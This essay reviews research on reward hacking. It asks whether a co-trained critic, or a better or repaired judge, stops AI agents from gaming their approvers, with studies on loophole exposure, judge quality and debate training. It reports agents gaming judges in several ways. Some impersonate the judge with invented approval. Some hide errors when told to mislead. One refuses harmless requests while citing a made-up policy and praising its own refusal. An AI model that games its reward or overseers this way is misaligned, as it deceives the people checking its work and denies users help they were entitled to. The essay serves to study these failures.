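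The original team replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, since a rater with three minutes can't check a long article either. Their critics agree that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead people.

The false-positive rates still show how badly a trained model can fool careful people, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary training would produce one. The question-answering agent usually had no honest way to earn its reward, because it couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize one. The rerun suggests that gaming can recede when good work is possible and rewarded. A critic that has read the passage might help ensure that good work is rewarded, so the dispute somewhat weakens the sceptics' case.

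### Raising the barrier

The 2026 essay on reward hacking as institutional design makes a milder sceptical argument, that critics will help for a while. On this view, training is like a ball rolling downhill. The behaviour people want is a shallow valley, and beyond a ridge lies a deeper one where the agent games its score. A better reward model or monitor raises the ridge, which may keep the ball in place for a long time but doesn't remove the deeper valley.

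The essay gives two reasons to expect an agent to find a way to game its scorer eventually. An agent on a long task has too many possible actions for anyone to block every exploit. Developers also keep adding optimization power, while people fix exploits by hand. Training the scorer against the agent helps with the second problem because the two then improve together.

A critic doesn't supply the missing information about what people want. The agent can try any number of actions and get a score for each, but the scorer learns what people want from a limited number of human judgements. When the agent does something ambiguous, the scorer has no oracle to check whether it was cheating. A critic trained on the judge's verdicts has the same problem. It could learn a lot about what sways the judge from another million debates without learning anything new about what the user wanted.

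Even so, the limit at which every defence fails may be very far off, and developers don't need a perfect approver if gaming it takes more effort than doing the job properly.

### A later peak or a higher one

An older experiment offers a way to tell whether a critic makes the agent better or only postpones the decline. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimization pressure increases. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the proxies. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

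They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Best-of-N has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The team chose this curve using samples of up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

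The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. A critic could therefore move the peak later without raising it, as these invented values show.

| Approver (invented numbers) | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $d$ at peak | $N$ at peak | Quality at peak | Quality at $d=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2 | about 150 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Critic that delays the decline | 0.6 | 0.10 | 3 | about 22,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
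| Critic that also improves the agent | 1.0 | 0.167 | 3 | about 22,000 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The delaying critic might attack good work as well as bad, which would slow the agent's learning from the start. Late in a long run, the critic would look much better than the judge alone, with quality at 0.8 rather than zero. But a developer who stopped the judge-alone run at the right time would have had a better agent.

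Developers need ground truth to find the right moment to stop training, and they mostly use an approver where they have none. Kenton and colleagues value a lasting peak for this reason. Delaying the decline is therefore useful, but a comparison made only at the end of a run can't show whether the critic did more than that. Testing this requires comparing the peaks, then training further to see whether the assisted agent declines too.

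In Gao and colleagues' experiments, bigger proxy models lowered $\beta$ and made the peaks later and higher. If a critic works like a better reward model, supporters can expect the same. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which bends down more gently than the curve for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

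Gao and colleagues tested no critics and didn't expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warn that their curves may no longer hold once models can. An agent that argues its case to a judge is closer to that situation than any model they tested.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to the picture. In their model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

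$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimization buys no more real quality and risks overshooting. Their formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very closely. The logarithm is harsh: doubling the best possible gain would take the fourth power of the data, so a thousand comparisons would have to become a trillion.

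This supports the milder sceptics' point about information, since a critic adds no human comparisons. But a language-model judge already has far more knowledge than a set of comparisons could teach it. If the judge can recognise that corrupting stored data is bad but didn't check for it, a critic can improve the reward without any new human feedback. The bound by Aouad and colleagues doesn't measure how much unused knowledge of this kind a judge has.

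### Where the two sides part

Sceptics and supporters disagree most directly about what the agent does when one kind of gaming stops working. Sceptics expect it to switch from blank names to corrupted records, while supporters expect a proper repair to eventually become the easiest way to get a high score. Experiments that track particular loopholes have measured such shifts and can show whether the next loophole is as easy to find and as harmful as the last.

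They also disagree about whether the gains last, which calls for runs that continue well past the point where the agent stops improving.

In practice, critics have also learned to win with unfounded objections, and it is disputed how much this harms what the agent learns.

A fourth point of dispute is whether the critic and the agent miss the same flaws. Suppose each of them, checking the agent's work alone, would overlook 20% of its flaws. If their oversights are unrelated, only 4% of the flaws escape both. If they overlook the same flaws, 20% still escape and the critic adds nothing. Wang and colleagues think that evaluators and agents that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots.

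Finally, much of the training evidence comes from mathematics, where experimenters can check whether an answer is right. An agent's proposed step may have no clear right answer. Whether a change to a program is good can depend on what the user meant, on files the judge hasn't seen, or on what happens a month later. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective tasks.

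## What training exploits once the approver is improved

The most direct tests of what an agent does once one kind of gaming stops working use judges without critics. These tests are more direct because researchers can block a single exploit, or swap in a better judge, and keep the rest of the training the same.

### Which loophole the agent finds first

A judge can have loopholes that no agent ever uses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which one an agent would exploit first. They reasoned that training can reinforce a bad answer only if the agent writes it and the judge accepts it. Suppose a certain pattern makes up a share $p$ of the agent's answers, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of the answers that follow it, so that $f$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. If the agent writes $N$ answers at each training step,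 the pattern earns on average

$$N \times p \times f$$

rewards a step. Lyu and colleagues call this the pattern's exposure.

They tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solving mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each judge compared the agent's answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. Even with the correct answer to compare against, such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. They picked 14 such patterns and measured how often each judge accepted each one on 471 problems.

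The agent wrote only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses on its own, so the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with answers that showed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the agent, so that a pattern common in one version was rare in another. This let them separate the effect of how often the agent already used a pattern from the effect of the judge's errors.

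The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each, with 256 answers per step. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers on test problems had risen by five percentage points and stayed there for a second check. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12, and the agent's habits alone did so in 2. In 5 of the 12, the first pattern exploited ranked highest on neither factor.

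Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of training steps before exploitation began, as if each pattern had to be rewarded a certain number of times first. That number ranged from 234 to 804 rewards.

A judge can therefore be accurate and still be easy to exploit. One judge in the study, a version of another with extra training in checking answers, scored 97.9% on an even mix of right and wrong answers, while the original scored 93.3%. But the version with extra training accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, far more often than the original did. On hard problems, the agent exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

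### When one loophole closes

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict. The agent still found something to exploit in all four. Two of the runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, but this did not change which pattern the agent settled on, because it had already been moving toward a different one. The other two blocked the pattern that the agent had settled on in the corresponding main run. In those two, exploitation moved to a different pattern and started only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

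The team recorded its predictions before these runs. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In the run that exposure got wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the agent's ordinary answers, so the agent gained almost nothing by writing the pattern. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a loophole has to score higher than the agent's ordinary answers to be reinforced.

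The same comparison explains why one exploit sometimes replaces another without any repair. In six runs across the study, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once the first exploit fills most of the answers, the group's average rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can spread. Three of these second patterns had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, lower than those of any pattern the agent exploited in the main runs, so an audit before training would have ranked them as minor.

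Although the results so far favour the sceptics, two thirds of the main runs showed no exploitation. There was none in the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were already accepting more than 60% of the agent's answers to those problems, so each accepted exploit gave the agent much less advantage than it would have on hard ones. This fits the rerun of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which gaming disappeared once the agent could earn its reward by working out the right answer.

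On the hard problems, 13 of the 21 runs with planted patterns had at least one pattern with an exposure of 1.92 or more, and the agent exploited something in 12 of those 13. In the other eight runs, no pattern reached 1.92 and the agent exploited nothing, even though several of the judges still had loopholes. At least over 300 steps, this counts against the strongest sceptical claim, that an agent denied one exploit always finds another.

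How far this carries over to larger agents is unclear. The study used one small model and 14 known patterns, which the agent had to be taught. A larger agent might invent patterns that nobody thought to measure.

### What the formula would mean for a critic

Lyu and colleagues did not test critics, so applying their formula to one is an extrapolation. The formula still gives a way to tell whether a critic reduces approval gaming or only moves it.

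Suppose an agent writes 256 responses per training step. Pattern X makes up 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Pattern Y makes up 1%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The judge then rewards X about $256 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 \approx 3.1$ times per step and Y about $256 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 2.3$ times.

| Approver (invented numbers) | X accepted | Rewards a step from X | Y accepted | Rewards a step from Y | First exploit |
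|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 3.1 | 90% | 2.3 | X |
| Critic that exposes X | 10% | 0.5 | 90% | 2.3 | Y |
| Critic that exposes X and Y | 10% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 | Probably neither |

The first critic stops X, but the agent learns Y instead. Under the timing rule the team fitted to its main runs, exploitation would start at about step 120 rather than step 90. A developer who checked only for X would think the problem was solved.

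The second critic leaves both patterns at an exposure of about 0.5, well below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which exploitation appeared in the main runs. It does this even though the judge still accepts one in five examples of Y. But the main runs lasted only 300 steps. If the timing rule held far beyond its data, exploitation at an exposure of 0.5 would appear around step 560, so a longer run might still produce it.

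A better reason to expect the second critic to keep working comes from the runs with only two planted patterns, where the judges accepted 21% to 22% of the agent's answers before training began. If they accepted the same share here, both X and Y would now score below the agent's ordinary work, and training would make them rarer.

Unfounded objections to good answers could undo this. If they cut the ordinary acceptance rate from 22% to 12%, Y's 20% rate would be above average again.

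The calculation also treats each pattern as fixed and covers only listed patterns, so a blind spot that the agent hits fairly often would defeat both critics in the table.

### Whether a better judge is harder to fool

A developer could also replace the judge with a better one, which might shrink many loopholes at once. Kenton and colleagues expect gaming to get worse when the judge is weaker than the agent, but it isn't clear whether gaming depends on the gap between the two or on the judge's own quality. If it depends on the gap, the judge has to improve as much as the agent does. Otherwise, a good judge might work for several generations of agents.

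*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate these two explanations. The study trained agents with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using 12 pairings of an agent with a frozen judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer.

Training made the judges accept more answers without making the agents noticeably better. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller agent's test answers that were accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted wrong answers looked like normal solutions. In one, every step was correct until the agent added up the final total wrongly.

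Wang compared judges by measuring how much of each judge's room for further error the agent had used up. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, the agent has used up half of the remaining 80%. Against Qwen2.5 judges, the smaller agent used up 98% of this room when the judge had 1.5 billion parameters, 82% at 3 billion and 37% at 7 billion. Larger judges also did better in the other two families, but the family mattered a lot too. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the figures for the three families were 37%, 67% and 85%.

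Across all 12 pairings, agents fooled a judge less deeply if it had been better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training (a correlation of −0.69). The gap explanation, that a judge is harder to fool when it has a bigger lead over its agent, did badly in two comparisons planned in advance. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over its agent than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over a larger agent, so it should have taken at least as long to fool. But the smaller judge's agent used up half the room for error by about step 26, while the larger judge's agent took until about step 90.

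These results slightly favour the judge's own quality as the explanation. Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and a blind test of early warning signs on three new judges was inconclusive. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it solved the problems about as well as the agent did. The study therefore provides little evidence about overseers who are clearly weaker than the agent, which is the situation critics are meant for.

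In a control experiment, the reward came from the correct answers instead of the judges. The larger agent's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges were probably the reason it didn't improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller agent made no clear gain even with correct rewards, so its flat accuracy under the judges doesn't show that they were the cause.

In this study, a better judge mostly prevented harm. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, both agents finished as accurate as they began, but under a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, the smaller agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Even the Qwen judge came to accept about half of the wrong answers. The kind of error a judge makes also matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors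 suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Another way to improve a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key, such as writing an essay. They borrowed the design Gao and colleagues had used for reward models. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold" judge. It scored many example responses, and the team trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before scoring. The team then trained three small agents against these judges and had the gold judge score the results.

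Every judge that scored without reasoning was gamed. By the end of training, most agents were getting the top mark from their own judge while their mark from the gold judge fell. The judges ranged from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger ones generally delayed the decline and raised the peak gold mark, but none prevented the decline. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a marking scheme that the gold judge had written for each request didn't prevent it either.

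The agents' gold scores kept rising with reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The experiment was a success if judged only by these scores.

The team then inspected 100 outputs from an agent built on Llama 3.1 and found one strategy throughout. The agent had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite a made-up policy that forbade them, and add a glowing assessment of its own refusal. The gold judge gave these refusals high marks, even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against this strategy.

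The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the agent beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. The agent has 8 billion parameters but ranked above several much larger models. The other two agents, built on different models, scored much lower.

So the better approver here moved the gaming from faults that the gold judge could detect to faults that it couldn't, and didn't produce a better agent. This may be because the team showed the reasoning judges the gold judge's reasoning during training. When they trained some judges without it, the agents fooled only their own judge, and the gold judge gave them lower scores. A judge that closely imitates the gold judge probably shares more of its weaknesses, so an agent that learns to fool the copy also fools the original.

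Wang's study offers slight evidence of the same effect. Wrong answers that fooled the weakest Qwen judge mostly did not fool a judge from another model family, but those that fooled the stronger Qwen judges sometimes did. Some of that difference arises because the scoring program misread correct answers as wrong.

If experimenters testing a critic use another language model to measure quality, an agent that games its approver may also game that model. Gaming that has only moved would then look like improvement. Answer keys and hidden tests are safer measures.

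### Repairing the approver as training goes on

A fixed judge, however good, gives the agent a fixed target. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, added a detector that learns from attacks. In the first stage, a model called the Hacker learns to get undeserved high scores from a frozen reward model, while a small classifier called the Auditor learns to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor is updated only when the Hacker is evading it. It also keeps training on difficult old exploits so that it doesn't forget them, a problem that Irving and colleagues had worried about in debate.

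In the second stage, the team trains the real agent, and the Auditor cuts the reward for any response that looks like an exploit. These are the results for an agent built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who wrongly disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
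| Games the tests on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Solves coding tasks on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor cut gaming by a lot, and the agent solved slightly more coding tasks than it did with ordinary training. This is good evidence that a second model can reduce gaming overall, even though the Auditor reads activations rather than arguing with a judge. But the agent still gamed the tests almost five times as often as it had before training. The results from Liu and colleagues are also a reason for some caution about these measurements, because a GPT-4 classifier decided what counted as gaming.

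Beigi and colleagues describe the retrained reward model as a "one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around" and say that the Auditor works continuously. The Auditor does score every response, but the team freezes it before the real agent starts training, so it can't learn from anything new that this agent tries. They argue that it doesn't need to, because the Hacker has already attacked it harder than an ordinary agent would. That may be true of the exploits the Hacker found, but the Auditor's protection was much weaker against a kind of exploit it hadn't seen. When trained only on agents that give in to users, it reduced gaming on coding tasks from 61.3% to 48.2%.

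If developers kept finding exploits and repairing the approver, the agent might eventually run out of ones worth using. None of these studies shows that happening, and two others suggest it could take a long time.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained a model on a reward that three families of exploit could fool. Once the model was hacking about 40% of the time, the researchers copied it and trained each copy on a different reward. When the new reward closed two of the three families, hacking concentrated on the one still open. A copy trained on the true reward used the exploits less, but when the researchers probed it directly, the learned tendency behind the hacking was about as strong as before. Completely repairing an approver might therefore change what an agent does while leaving it ready to exploit the next flawed approver.

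*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied repeated patching for longer. Its simulated environments imitate how societies close loopholes in their rules, covering topics such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. A model looks for exploits, and the system adds patches against the ones the model finds. The researchers extended this process from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments. The best scores came early in most of them, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end.

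Many of the patches ruled out an exploit's wording but not its mechanism, so the model rephrased the exploit and kept using it. A critic that learns to object specifically to blank names could fail in the same way, because the agent might fill them with a placeholder, which is no better for the customer. Exploits learned through reinforcement learning needed about as many separate patches as those found by searching over prompts, but they survived much longer as patches were added. A developer who looks for loopholes only by prompting may therefore underestimate how long the trained ones will last.

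Repair may still help when the count of loopholes grows, because the later ones may be rarer or earn less reward. In this study, some later outputs kept the same mechanism but scored poorly. Lyu and colleagues' reasoning suggests that repair could succeed with many loopholes still open, as long as the agent rarely used them or the judge rarely accepted the outputs that did. Eight of their runs on hard problems began in roughly that state and stayed free of exploitation for 300 steps. Nobody in these studies started with an agent that was already gaming its approver and repaired the approver until the agent reached that state.

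## What happened to agents trained against a critic-assisted judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether a critic improves the agent. They graded agents trained with and without a critic against answers kept out of training. The agents trained with a critic reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it. Those trained without one peaked early, then got worse at mathematics while the judge's scores kept rising. However, the two kinds of agent trained at different speeds, which makes the lasting advantage harder to interpret.

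### How the experiment measured gaming

The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Half were for training and half for validation. The agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems when it tried them itself. The agent started slightly below that and overtook the judge after a little training.

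The agent's reward $r$ was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour. In runs with a critic, the critic earned $1 - r$. In another run, the agent's reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team treats that run as a rough upper limit on how much an agent could learn from a judge's verdicts.

To track how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, the team uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that are right, and $q$ the share of all answers that the judge accepts. The coefficient can then be written as

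$$\mathrm{MCC} = (t - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness has an MCC of about 0. For example, suppose 70 of an agent's 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so it is 85% accurate and its MCC is 0.63. Later it accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. It is still 72% accurate, but its MCC has dropped to 0.20. Accuracy understates the decline because a judge that accepted every solution would still be 70% accurate.

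Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking. That definition is reasonable, but the MCC, like the false-positive rate, can get worse because the critic has eliminated the easy errors, so the agent's own accuracy is the better measure.

### A higher peak and a longer plateau

| Source of reward | Training runs | Best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
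| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The claim that a critic recovers 45% of the gap comes from these figures, taken to one more decimal place:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The gain is about two percentage points, and the 45% is a rough estimate. The lower end of the team's 95% interval for the critic runs is 73.7%. Putting that value in the formula, with the others unchanged, lowers the share of the gap that the critic recovers to 23%. The size of the gap is also uncertain because its upper limit comes from a single run.

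The team calculates a 99.87% probability that the peak with the critic really is higher than the peak with the judge alone, but warns that this figure is too high. The calculation treats every answer as an independent trial, although the agent answers each question several times and tends to get a hard question wrong every time. If the answers contain only a quarter as much independent information as their number suggests, the same two-point difference would give a probability of about 93%.

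The team's method of choosing each run's peak may also favour the critic. It picked the training step with the best validation results, then used those same results as the run's score. This inflates every run's score slightly, because the best of many noisy readings is partly luck. A run that stays near its best for a long time has more chances for a lucky reading than one that peaks briefly. The effect is probably small, but the difference it could distort is also small.

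The difference is clearer after the peak. In the judge-alone runs, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the agent's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level. Kenton and colleagues think this plateau matters more in practice than the higher peak. It is also evidence against the claim that a critic brings no gain, at least on these problems and for runs of this length.

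Accuracy could stay level even if the agent and critic kept changing tactics in response to each other, with neither making lasting progress. To check for this, the team matched agents against critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run. Agents improved against a given critic for about the first 40% of the run, and critics improved against a given agent for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycles of the kind Irving and colleagues had worried about.

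The judge's MCC also held up for much longer with a critic, but it eventually slipped, so a much longer run might still end in decline.

### What the agents learned to write

Without a critic, the agent learned to add commentary in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote with more authority, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

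In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the one on top. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the agent had to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. It reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after some of the others are done, so the right answer is 704. The agent then wrote a long passage of invented approval, including the line "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the solution. No critic took part in this run, but the agent's prompt mentioned one, which probably explains the reference to Bob.

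Tricks like this carry over easily to new problems because they work on any problem. When the team trained agents on only a fifth of the problems, their reward on those problems rose faster, but they were less accurate on new ones. Accuracy fell more for agents rewarded using the true answers than for agents rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. If they are right, a few exploitable problems in a training set could teach an agent tricks that it then uses on many others.

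The agent trained with a critic didn't develop the impersonation habit. It still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, so some gaming may have remained. The team says it doesn't fully understand which kinds of gaming the critic prevents.

In one transcript, the critic helped the judge catch an error, as supporters hope it will. The agent had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It assumed that the numbers could reach the most extreme case allowed by a condition they must satisfy. Its answer was about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. In under 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that extreme case. The judge checked this, agreed and rejected the solution. Without the critique, a hurried judge could easily have missed the error, because it changed the answer by less than 1%. The researchers chose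 the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Weaker judges and agents told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also made the judge much weaker by turning off its hidden reasoning and keeping its visible reply under fifty words, so it could hardly solve a problem for itself. Agents trained on its verdict alone learned to game it very quickly, writing things like "The judge is convinced". The judge's MCC held up best when there was a critic and the agent could rebut the critique, less well with critique only, and worst with neither. The agent's validation accuracy followed the same order.

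With the rebuttal, agents trained against the weak judge were nearly as accurate as agents trained against the normal judge with only a critique. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge in preliminary runs, probably because the critique alone kept that judge accurate. Help from the debaters seems to matter more when the judge is weaker, which is encouraging for a future in which people oversee models more capable than they are. However, the weak judge was a language model from the same family as the agent, and people may fail in different ways.

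In other runs, the prompt told the agent to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training the agent obeyed, sometimes clumsily. In one solution it hid an error but also wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". For another problem, it had to find a number whose square root, cube root and so on, up to the eighth root, all round down to different integers. It showed that its method had found nothing, then answered 1024 anyway. The seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and the judge rejected the answer.

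The agent soon learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as an honestly prompted agent's. This also happened without a critic, so the recovery is not evidence that critics help. The recovery suggests that solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward than defending a wrong answer. The critic made its usual difference later, when agents trained with the judge alone began to game it.

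When the critic was instructed to push the judge towards the wrong verdict, the agent still reached about the usual peak, although the weak judge became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues call these prompts a mild test. An agent that had learned to deceive during training might not stop as readily as one that had only been told to deceive.

### Could slower training explain the result?

Training two players at once was unstable, so the team cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, to a quarter of the judge-alone rate for the debate runs. About half of each batch also went to training the critic. As a rough estimate, each step may have changed how the agent wrote solutions only an eighth as much as in the judge-alone runs. The true ratio could be quite different, because many training algorithms rescale their updates and this one is proprietary.

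Gaming usually gets worse as optimization pressure builds up, so an agent that learns more slowly would show less gaming after the same number of steps, even if the critic did nothing to discourage it. In the judge-alone runs, 90% of solutions impersonated the judge 30% of the way through training. An agent learning at a quarter of that speed would need 120% of the run to reach the same level, so the run would end first. The absence of impersonation in the debate runs is therefore weaker evidence for the critic's effect than it first appears.

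The obvious control is a judge-alone run with the same low learning rate and half the batch size, but Kenton and colleagues don't report one in the main paper or its appendices. They also don't compare the agents at equal distances from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues did with KL divergence.

Some of the results are still hard to explain by slower training. Slowing a run stretches its whole curve, so the rise and the later fall lengthen by the same factor. The debate agents took about 40% of the run to reach their plateau and stayed there for the remaining 60%. The judge-alone agents peaked quickly and then declined. If they had trained more slowly, they would probably still have begun to decline well before the debate runs ended.

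Stretching a curve doesn't raise its peak either. A lower learning rate could raise it for other reasons, since smaller steps sometimes lead to better solutions, but there is no evidence on whether that happened here.

The weak-judge runs come closer to a fair comparison. Both forms of debate train several turns at once, so solution-writing gets about half of the training with a critique alone and about a third with a rebuttal as well. This difference is far smaller than the one between debate and the judge-alone runs, yet the rebuttal clearly improved the judge's stability. In preliminary debate runs without limits on the critic's visible output, accuracy collapsed, so training two players isn't enough to keep an agent stable.

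The team also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one. Agents gamed that judge even faster than the ordinary one. In the other, the agent had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Critics did better than both alternatives, although neither run settles the question of training speed.

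The agent and critic share one model, which also makes the gain harder to interpret. Practice at finding errors might make the agent better at avoiding them, in which case some of the gain would come from the critic training rather than from more accurate rewards. The two roles might also interfere with each other, as the team suspects, and the measured gain would then be too small. A run with separate models for the agent and critic could help distinguish these effects, but it would need about twice the memory.

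The critic probably reduced gaming in these experiments, but nobody knows how much of the long plateau is due to it. If the missing control were run, the critic's effect on the plateau could turn out to be considerably smaller than it appears.

### A smaller experiment with open models

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller models that anyone can download. The agent and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The researchers tried a short debate, in which the critic replied once to the solution, and a longer one, in which the agent answered the critique and the critic replied again.

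The agent's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. The gain was largest when the reward came from the true answers and smallest when it came from the judge alone, with both forms of debate in between. When the researchers replaced the weak judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, these differences mostly disappeared. That stronger judge could recognize nearly every correct solution at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

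In this experiment, the accuracy of the agent trained against the judge alone never collapsed, so the critic had no severe gaming to prevent. Its benefit probably came from making the weak judge's rewards more informative. The experiment is some evidence that training with a critic produces better agents, but little evidence about whether a critic stops gaming.

The agent kept improving even as the judge got worse. After about 50 steps of the longer debate, the critic had learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Training could still work because it compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each one relative to their average. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, for example, correct solutions still score above average, and the agent learns to write more of them. If the objections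 had led the judge to reject correct solutions more often than wrong ones, the agent would have got worse.

The researchers rightly present these runs as only an illustration. The published curves come from a single random seed. The team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the judge-alone prompts and ran no comparison with a frozen critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting agent had already largely mastered the problems. They think this led the researchers to limit the agent's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which handicapped the agent and left it room to improve. An agent recovering from an artificial handicap may not behave like one learning something new.

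### Does the critic have to learn too?

Kenton and colleagues call co-training essential because, in their preliminary runs, frozen critics worked no better than having no critic, or worked worse. This is little evidence for such a strong conclusion, since they published no figures for those runs and mention them in the same sentence as another failed variant that allowed draws.

Experiments by Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, seem to suggest the opposite. A fixed critic often improved the selected solutions, but making the critic stronger produced no measurable further improvement. The group simulated training with best-of-N sampling rather than training any models. It applied best-of-N separately to the agent and the critic, which let it vary the optimization pressure on each independently.

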